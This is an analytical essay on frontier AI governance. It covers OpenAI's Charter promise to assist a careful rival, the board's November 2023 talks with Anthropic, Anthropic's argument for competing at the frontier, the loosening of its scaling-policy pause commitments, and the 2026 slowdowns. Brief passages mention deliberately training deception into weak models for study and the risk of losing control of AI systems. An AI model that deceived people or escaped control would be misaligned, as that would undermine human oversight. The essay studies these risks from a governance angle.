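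The more generous interpretation is that OpenAI replaced a narrow promise with a broader one. The Charter's condition was always hard to apply, and it assumed that a single careful project would come close to AGI before OpenAI. In 2026 several developers are at a similar stage, and a commitment to solve shared problems before anyone proceeds might do more good than a rule for choosing a winner. OpenAI has acted on this idea to some extent. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

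In October Altman went further, describing to his staff three ways to limit the speed of AI development, according to a report by The Information relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). The first was an international body that would inspect frontier developers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The second was to merge the largest labs, or at least their research, into a single organisation that would supply new models to cooperating countries. The third was for one company to reach self-improving AI first and use its wealth to cut off everyone else's computing power, which Altman called a bad outcome. Two people familiar with the meeting thought he preferred the international body.

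Altman had been discussing similar ideas since at least May 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever called for an inspection agency and suggested that governments might set up a project that many existing efforts could join. He had already proposed coordinated slowdowns in the essay that cited the stop-and-assist commitment, so he evidently did not think then that collaboration made the commitment unnecessary. This counts against the view that collaboration replaced the promise. In 2026 he still proposed collaborating but did not mention yielding to another developer.

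The two commitments also lead to different actions. If Anthropic were careful, well ahead of OpenAI and had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, then under the Charter OpenAI should stop competing and help. Under the April principles, it could work with Anthropic on safety for six months, agree that they had solved the serious problems, and then try to overtake it. If three developers were close to AGI and none knew how to control what it was building, it would be unclear what the Charter required of OpenAI, because it is doubtful that any of the three would count as safety-conscious. Altman's principle would apply, and it points towards waiting. It covers more situations than the old promise did, including some of the most dangerous ones, but it does not commit OpenAI to letting another developer win.

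OpenAI's wording also became weaker, from "we commit" in 2018 to "we expect" in 2026. Under the later wording, OpenAI would not break a promise if it found no suitable partner to collaborate with.

OpenAI has since given a principled reason for continuing to compete. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards and deliberate limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that, from a commercial perspective, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In the Charter, OpenAI had treated competition late in AGI development as a danger. Competition can both spread power and encourage haste, so the company may sincerely hold both views. But if competition protects the public from any one company, dropping out to help the leader would remove some of that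 protection, and OpenAI's directors could refuse on those grounds without mentioning money.

Money would still be an obvious motive. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are organised, Lévesque (2026) argues that all three put finance ahead of mission when the two are in tension, despite their different legal structures. The Safety and Security Committee's two requests to delay a model are at least a partial exception to this sweeping conclusion. However, a company can still earn money from a delayed model, while it may never recover what it gives up by yielding to a competitor.

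On this evidence, OpenAI has stopped treating the promise as part of its plans but has not formally withdrawn it. The promise survives mainly because two attorneys general insisted on keeping the Charter. The attorneys general can ask OpenAI's executives what they would do if a careful rival came close to AGI first, and whether Microsoft or any other investor could still stop them from doing it.

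## The OpenAI board's approach to Anthropic in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leaders. This is the only known case of a leading AI developer's board discussing whether to hand its company to a rival. The talks ended within days, and two of the directors still disagree about who wanted the merger.

### The sequence of events

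On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. The four were Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman quit the company, and Murati became interim chief executive.

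The call with Anthropic probably took place the next day. Sutskever, questioned under oath in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, said the merger was proposed on Saturday, then said it might have been Sunday. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call. The directors then spoke to Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela, and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical difficulties, and that the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

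On Sunday the board gave the interim post to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. On Monday employees, including Sutskever, signed a public letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By that evening 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

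*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had voted against him left. Only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The employees forced the board to take Altman back, but if Sutskever's dates are right, they did not stop the merger with Anthropic, because those talks had failed before the staff letter appeared.

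### Who approached whom

Journalists reported that week that OpenAI had approached Anthropic first. In *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, Dastin and Dugar cited two people briefed on the matter, who said that the board had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies, and that he had declined both. The Information, which broke the story, relied on one person with direct knowledge, who described the merger approach as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to become OpenAI's chief executive, a job he quickly turned down because of his position at Anthropic.

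Sutskever gave a different but hesitant account. He testified that he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had initiated contact. He then said that "they reached out", apparently meaning Anthropic, and that the plan was to merge with OpenAI and "take over its leadership". Yet moments earlier, when a lawyer asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic that month, he had said he knew only of speculation. His testimony is good evidence about the call itself, because he joined it, but poor evidence about how it came about.

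Sutskever was more certain about his colleagues' opinions. He said he had been "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed to him the most supportive. He did not definitely remember anyone arguing for a merger. After the transcript came out, Toner wrote "This part is false" in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. She denied that she had made the call happen and disagreed that the directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger.

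Toner's testimony, played at the trial in 2026, makes the disagreement look smaller. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*, Toner confirmed that the board had discussed a merger and having Amodei run OpenAI, and she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A director who disliked the idea could easily mistake a colleague's willingness to consider it for support.

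Both Sutskever and Toner had connections that might have coloured their accounts. Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion when he testified in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Toner had taken over her board seat from Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and criticised OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Because of these links, Toner could easily have telephoned Anthropic, or Sutskever could easily have assumed that she had.

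The reports and the testimony are consistent if the board first wanted Amodei as chief executive and he would not leave Anthropic. A merger would have let him run both companies, which would explain why he immediately refused the job while Anthropic's leaders were, by Sutskever's account, excited about merging. But neither Amodei nor the directors have confirmed this sequence in public testimony, and it does not establish who suggested the merger.

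### What the "practical obstacles" may have been

Sutskever testified that the proposal did not go ahead because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised, and that he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute makes the sensible guess that the obstacles concerned the two companies' agreements with investors.

Microsoft had promised OpenAI as much as $13 billion and supplied its computing power. It had obtained the power to block mergers in 2019, and if it still had that power, it could have refused. Anthropic had taken money from Google and Amazon, Microsoft's competitors in cloud computing. A merger would have made all three part-owners of the same company unless somebody bought one of them out. They would also have had to agree on whose data centres would train the company's models and who could sell those models. Microsoft had no obvious reason to agree to a merger, since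 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was backing Altman.

There was also too little time for a merger, because OpenAI's board needed a chief executive within days. Two companies of this size would normally spend months inspecting each other's accounts and contracts, and competition authorities would probably have wanted to examine a deal between two leading developers.

The employees would have been another difficulty, even though their letter came later. Many had a financial stake in OpenAI, which a merger would have exchanged for a stake in a company whose value nobody had agreed on. Their new managers would have been people who left OpenAI in 2020 after disagreeing with its leaders about safety and governance. Employees who disliked the idea of a merger could easily find other work. Microsoft promised jobs to all of them, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered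 to match OpenAI researchers' salaries.

Anthropic may also have had less to gain from a merger than it first seemed. By Monday, OpenAI's customers were contacting Anthropic and other developers in case the crisis continued, and rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic could win customers and staff without taking on OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft or its rebellious workforce.

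### "Consistent with the mission"

During the negotiations over Altman's return, OpenAI's executives and a company lawyer told the directors that their decision could destroy the company. Toner answered, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." In their letter, the employees quoted the last few words as something the board had told OpenAI's leadership team, and gave this as one of their reasons for thinking the directors unfit to oversee the company.

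Toner explained the remark a few weeks later in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, republished by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. The lawyer had claimed that the directors had to resign immediately because they would breach their legal duties if the company fell apart. She took this as intimidation. She said she had meant that OpenAI's existence was not, by definition, necessary for its mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

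The principle that OpenAI's destruction could serve its mission is hard to fault. The Charter's duty to humanity and its promise to yield to another developer make sense only if the company's survival can matter less than its purpose. Sutskever also testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but said that it "definitely" would not have done so in November 2023.

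Toner's principle did not mean that this particular collapse would do any good. If the company had broken up that week, most of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and a great deal of computing power. They would have kept building powerful AI for a company that no nonprofit controlled and that had not promised to yield to anyone. An orderly transfer to a developer the board trusted would have been very different, but Anthropic had apparently already turned that down.

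The employees had several reasons to reject the remark. In their letter, printed in full in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they wrote that their work on safety and governance shaped "global norms" and that millions of people used their products. On this view, destroying OpenAI would directly damage the mission. They also complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations against Altman. After seeing their chief executive dismissed without a detailed explanation, they were unlikely to interpret the board's words charitably. The letter did not mention the lawyer's threat, so employees who had not been in the room could easily read a reply about legal duties as indifference to their jobs.

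Money no doubt mattered too, but the revolt is poor evidence of how much. Altman's return would protect employees' shares, their colleagues and, as his supporters saw it, the mission. According to Quartz, Toner later said that staff had been presented with a stark choice between getting Altman back and seeing OpenAI destroyed. Someone who believed this and cared only about the mission could have signed the same letter as someone who cared only about money.

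### Whether the board was keeping the Charter's promise

A merger would have put OpenAI's researchers, models and computers under Amodei, who had once argued for including the stop-and-assist commitment in the Charter. This would have resembled the assistance to a rival that the Charter describes. But the commitment applies when a careful rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, which was not the problem the directors were dealing with.

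The directors have consistently attributed their decision to remove Altman to his conduct. Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Shibu reported that OpenAI later said its own review had also found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The agreement between OpenAI and Toner on this point makes it more credible because they disagreed about much else.

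Safety was somewhat relevant. Toner also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and directors need reliable information to oversee safety properly. But this concern was about OpenAI's own management and gave no reason to think that Anthropic was about to build AGI. In their letter, OpenAI's employees described their own company as the world's leader, with the best models.

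Sutskever did not mention the promise when lawyers asked him about the merger talks. He told a lawyer who asked why he had opposed merging with Anthropic, "I just didn't want to." Toner did not mention it in her public reply to him either. Her remark about the mission comes closest to invoking the promise, but she was answering a threat about her legal duties and did not name a rival that deserved OpenAI's help. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* quotes Sutskever telling staff that the board removed Altman "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", so he evidently still wanted OpenAI to be the builder.

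Nothing in that answer suggests he thought Anthropic was careless. A witness facing hostile questions has good reason to keep his answers short, so he may have had a better argument that he didn't give. But he had just voted to dismiss his own chief executive for the sake of the mission, and he was still unwilling to let another safety-minded company take over.

The merger would also have left half of the promise unfulfilled, since the combined company would presumably have kept competing with Google and other developers. It might still have made the race safer by reducing the number of leading developers, as Armstrong and colleagues recommended, but only if OpenAI's employees had stayed. If most of them had moved to Microsoft, there would have been at least as many competitors as before.

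### Who had the power to yield

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, and four of them did so. McCauley testified that she had understood OpenAI's structure as designed to resist investors' pressure. The directors could also open merger talks with a competitor, but Anthropic was free to refuse, and Microsoft could probably have blocked an agreement.

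Employees had no formal vote, but they had power because they could leave together and take with them the knowledge that made OpenAI valuable. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave much more believable. Without it, employees would have had to find new jobs individually, and a team scattered across several companies could not have resumed its work. According to The Irish Times, the directors were prepared for a time to test whether people would really quit. Murati, who wanted Altman back, testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

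Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis took this to mean complete control, which overstates Microsoft's power, since it had not prevented Altman's dismissal. But as an investor that could also supply OpenAI's computers, hire its staff and support its former chief executive, Microsoft had enough power that the board could not hand over a working company against Microsoft's wishes.

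The directors also told almost no one about their decision beforehand, because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. So the revolt does not prove that OpenAI's staff would reject every handover. A board might persuade enough of them to stay if it could show them evidence that a careful rival was close to AGI, and could promise them jobs and compensation. But it would need their trust to hand over the company, and earning that trust would be difficult if it had to act against the chief executive in secret, as it may need to.

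The formal powers have since changed at both companies. OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the business. At Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, an independent trust can choose four of the seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Stokel-Walker explains. Neither arrangement can make researchers work for a company they do not want to join. Nearly all of a developer's researchers could also threaten to leave for a rival they considered more careful, and its directors might then have to yield even if they wanted to keep competing.

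## Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier

Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to promise to stop competing with a careful rival. Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has made no such promise that is publicly known. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it made that promise depend on what its rivals do.

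### The argument for taking part

Two years after founding the company, its leaders explained their reasons in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps within a decade. Nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably, and they feared that competition would lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy ones. Taken together with the constitution that Anthropic later wrote for Claude, their case for building such systems anyway has four steps:

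- Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
- Research on making AI safe needs models at or near the frontier.
- A leading company can set standards that rivals and governments adopt.
- Selling models pays for the research and gives the company influence.

All four are empirical claims, although nobody can observe whether AI would have advanced as fast without Anthropic. To conclude that Anthropic should compete, one must also judge that these benefits outweigh the harm of adding a strong competitor. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about that because they accept different amounts of risk.

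Anthropic presents its strategy as making the best of a bad situation. Askell and Carlsmith write that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

### Progress without Anthropic

In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with greater size and more training data. They extrapolated from these laws and concluded in 2023 that the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years was more than 10 per cent, an estimate that looks cautious given the progress since then.

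An episode from 2022 is better evidence than the trend alone that progress would have continued without Anthropic. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Holding Claude back may have lost Anthropic the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, but the public still got one within months.

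However, this episode concerns a short delay in releasing one product, so it doesn't show that AGI would arrive just as soon if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's founders had also led the work on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, so they had helped cause some of the progress they now expected to continue without them.

### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

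Anthropic gave several reasons for studying large models. Some dangers, such as skilled deception, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps judge answers against written principles. Researchers also need to know whether a method that works today will still work on a bigger model. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from studying them.

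These are good reasons to study strong models, but they don't apply to all safety research. In the same document, Anthropic reported progress in working out the inner mechanisms of small language models. It also planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to do harm.

A researcher who needs a strong model does not need the strongest one. Anthropic said it worried that excessive caution would leave careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier", but a company a few months behind the leader would not have that problem. Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need control of the model to examine its workings and retrain it. They could have that control at any lab that gave safety enough priority, so this argument supports having a careful developer near the frontier but does not show that it must be Anthropic.

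### Whether rivals copy its safety practices

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as the company's models became more capable. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also added filters against requests for help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had done. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

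The timing fits Anthropic's account, but its rivals may have got the idea elsewhere. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in the first version of its policy that it was following a framework developed by Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, and ARC Evals, a model-testing organisation later renamed METR. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director now at Anthropic, also helped to develop and promote the idea. OpenAI and Google could have been responding to these outsiders, to governments or to Anthropic. Anthropic probably helped by showing that a company could adopt such a policy and still compete.

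Anthropic also seems to have influenced its rivals without being in first place. Two months after the policy appeared, OpenAI's employees were describing OpenAI as the world leader, with the best models. If Anthropic did have influence then, a company can set standards from second or third place.

Rivals and governments have been more willing to copy the cheaper parts of the policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the latest revision, observes that lawmakers can much more easily require what AI companies already do. They have not come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards, or a pause when those safeguards are missing. Anthropic's example can therefore help turn an affordable practice into law, but there is little sign that it can persuade others to accept a large commercial loss.

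In *Anthropic*, his critical notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak complained that the company had never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. The frameworks that followed are a partial answer. He also objected that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up. That objection has become more serious as the company has grown.

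### What Anthropic says about another developer succeeding

Anthropic's mission does not specify who should build transformative AI, and the company accepts that another developer could fulfil it. It also wants its safety methods to spread, and says that if the dangers are serious but manageable, its main contribution will be to find and share safe ways of training powerful AI.

Anthropic has no known commitment to yield to, merge with or assist a rival that gets close to AGI. The closest it has come was a brief discussion in November 2023 of a merger that would have put its own leaders in charge of both companies.

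A developer that has promised to pause must examine its own models and safeguards, and it can start again when the safeguards are ready. Promising to yield to a rival instead requires the developer to judge that rival's progress and trustworthiness, and it may have to stop even if its own work is safe. A developer can pause without anyone else's agreement, and doing so gives rivals only extra time.

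Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone is that the time it gave up would go to the next developer in line, whether or not that developer was careful. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research.

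OpenAI's promise avoids this problem because it applies only when a careful project is close to succeeding. Anthropic's reason for refusing to pause unilaterally therefore doesn't justify refusing to yield to a developer it trusts. Anthropic could reject both promises because it trusts no other developer enough, or because it doubts that anyone could judge a rival well enough, but it has published neither argument.

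### How the promise to pause changed

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety rules. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It would test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. It set its warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin, so that a model should trigger them before it became dangerous.

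Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. But the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments before using this exception.

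By May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came out, the company had given itself much more flexibility. It would still pause training if a model needed stronger security than it could provide, and in the worst case it would delete the model's weights. But if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would also acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the American government to regulate.

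How much Anthropic adds to the total risk depends on the kind of danger. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may not help them much more. The risk of losing control of an AI system is different, because each new system could fail independently. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a separate 5 per cent chance. Anthropic's system would then raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), an increase of almost half.

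The February 2026 revision went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company still promises certain protections whatever its rivals do, and regular public reports on its models' risks. It recommends much stronger safeguards for everyone, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic will delay its work to meet a higher standard in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress by automating research.

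In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and it will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose the argument would take nine months to complete. If Anthropic is a year ahead, it should wait all nine months, but if it is six months ahead, it need wait only until its lead stops being significant and may then proceed with the argument unfinished. Similarly, the leading developer in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues can be only as careful as its lead allows.

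The other situation is that competitors have such models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for safety. Anthropic promises to delay until it is at least as careful as they are, after which it can resume the race. It does not promise to yield, though such a promise would matter most here, because Anthropic would already have judged its rivals safe.

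Neither commitment applies when a single careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic would then decide for itself whether to pause. It added in April 2026 that it might pause in other cases too, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### Reasons for the change and replies to them

Anthropic says its original plan depended on clear warnings and on governments responding to them, and that neither happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not prove that a model can help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and developers have stronger models by the time such trials finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

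Some safeguards for later models also looked impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a more revealing reason. He wanted to remove the pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed the next danger thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the models would cross them within two years, and the safeguards then required could have meant pausing, perhaps for years. Staff assessing the models knew that finding a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that none had been crossed. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable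 judgements.

This is a weakness of such promises. An OpenAI board deciding whether a rival had a better-than-even chance of success would face the same temptation, because it could lose the company by answering honestly. Anthropic removed the penalty for an honest answer, which should make its risk reports more honest but also means that it need not stop anything when a report is frightening. It could instead have kept the penalty and given the decision to outsiders with no stake in the outcome.

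Critics answered Karnofsky in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could not go to the Sirens. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. A third objection was that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

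Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He suspects there is some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. In his view, these policies were meant to improve safeguards and prepare the way for regulation, and a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim. He also says Anthropic always stated in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

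That last claim is too generous to the 2023 version. Its emergency exception concerned an imminent global catastrophe, and its footnote on rivals suggested the opposite of the claim. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. The critics read the original text more accurately. But the text also let Anthropic's board amend the policy, so nobody should have taken the promise as permanent.

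Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause is stronger. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the usual picture of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would stop if it could be sure that the others would. These companies resemble the players in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model who never stop, and a pause that gives one of them the lead could do more harm than good. If an industry-wide pause looked possible, he would not want Anthropic to press ahead with high-risk systems. But he does not name the companies he thinks would take advantage of a pause, which makes his claim about them hard to test.

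Changing the policy may also have weakened the part of Anthropic's argument about setting standards. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now put no value on any lab's safety promises. If rivals copy the safeguards Anthropic adds, they may also follow it in dropping them. Karnofsky expects little harm from this, since he does not believe any frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy. If he is right, the original promise did little to restrain Anthropic either.

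### What standing aside would cost

Anthropic's commercial success has given it far more money for research than it had in 2023, and far more to lose. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Investors have supplied most of its reserves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic prepared before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

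This is good evidence that selling models can support frontier research, though it doesn't show how much of the money goes to safety.

The same November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic would need more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate to cover them, and its cash would cover about 15 per cent. It can expect to pay over several years while its revenue grows, but that growth depends on customers preferring its models to a rival's.

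Anthropic could probably afford a short pause. If it stopped training new models, kept selling its existing ones and lost half its revenue, while its costs stayed at their third-quarter level, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter. At that rate, $131 billion would last more than three years. This calculation is too optimistic, because the commitments will raise costs as new data centres come into use. Even so, they are a much greater danger to a company that stops for good than to one that stops for six months.

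A company that yielded to a rival would lose the future income it had counted on to pay its suppliers. Like OpenAI, Anthropic could transfer its rented computers to a rival only if the suppliers agreed and someone kept paying. Buying more computing power to stay at the frontier would make Anthropic's help more useful to a rival but also harder to give.

Anthropic's business plan adds another difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that the company has told investors its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic explains that its threshold for automated research is meant to capture the start of this kind of dramatic self-improvement. The ability Anthropic says it needs would therefore make its models "highly capable" and could require it to delay them.

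*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its own technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read this warning have less reason to feel cheated if Anthropic slows down. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

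The founders hold a majority of shareholder votes and would probably have the final say. Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can also overrule the independent trust. The founders could resist investors who opposed yielding more easily than OpenAI's directors could, but yielding would lose them a great deal of money. One LessWrong commenter made this point about Amodei, who stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares, and Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister Daniela. This financial interest is a good reason to want someone else to check Karnofsky's arguments, though it does not refute them.

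### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave up some sales in April 2026 when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools.

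Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay cost Anthropic income from what was probably its most valuable product, and the company seems to have waited without being bound by a formal promise to pause. The delay is fair evidence that Anthropic will put off a release when it sees a specific danger.

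The nine-week delay is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would let a rival win. The company kept developing models while it limited access to this model, and it may have had time to spare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in June that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If competitors were on the trend, the delay used up less than a third of Anthropic's lead.

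The episode also supports Anthropic's claim that convincing evidence of danger has to come from large models, because a company far behind the frontier could not have made the disclosure. Axios reported that the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, after years in which Anthropic's more general warnings had achieved little in Washington.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

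Some critics say that Anthropic promised not to push AI forward and then did. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

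Anthropic's written commitments did not include a promise to stay behind its rivals. In 2023 it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it must make "every effort" to stop safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. Its leaders may have said more in private. One LessWrong commenter believed Anthropic had promised to stay behind, but found that many of its employees disagreed.

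Anthropic has probably added to the pressure on other developers, whatever it promised, as Musk's warning to his staff about falling behind suggests. It is much harder to estimate how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result, because OpenAI, Google and others would have been competing anyway.

Anthropic answers that it foresaw this danger and accepted some of it. In 2023 it described a trade-off between speeding up dangerous technology and leaving the most careful researchers with outdated models. Its answer is reasonable if its work at the frontier has reduced the danger from AI by more than the extra competition has increased it. Anthropic can point to better safeguards, the spread of safety frameworks and the government's response to Mythos, but it has not published an estimate of the harm from that competition.

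In the same document, Anthropic promised that, until it had enough evidence to the contrary, it would act as though AI might be impossible to make safe. If it found that the problem was close to unsolvable, it might work towards "halting AI progress" while safety research caught up. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that, if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon its safeguards, Amodei should tell the public loudly that a pause was possible and desirable. Less than four months after the revision, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

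## The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in the summer and autumn of 2026, and in November Anthropic put off its next large training run. Both companies also asked for a way to slow all the leading developers together, so that none would fall behind by being careful.

### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

OpenAI had decided more than a year earlier what it might do if a rival took fewer precautions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

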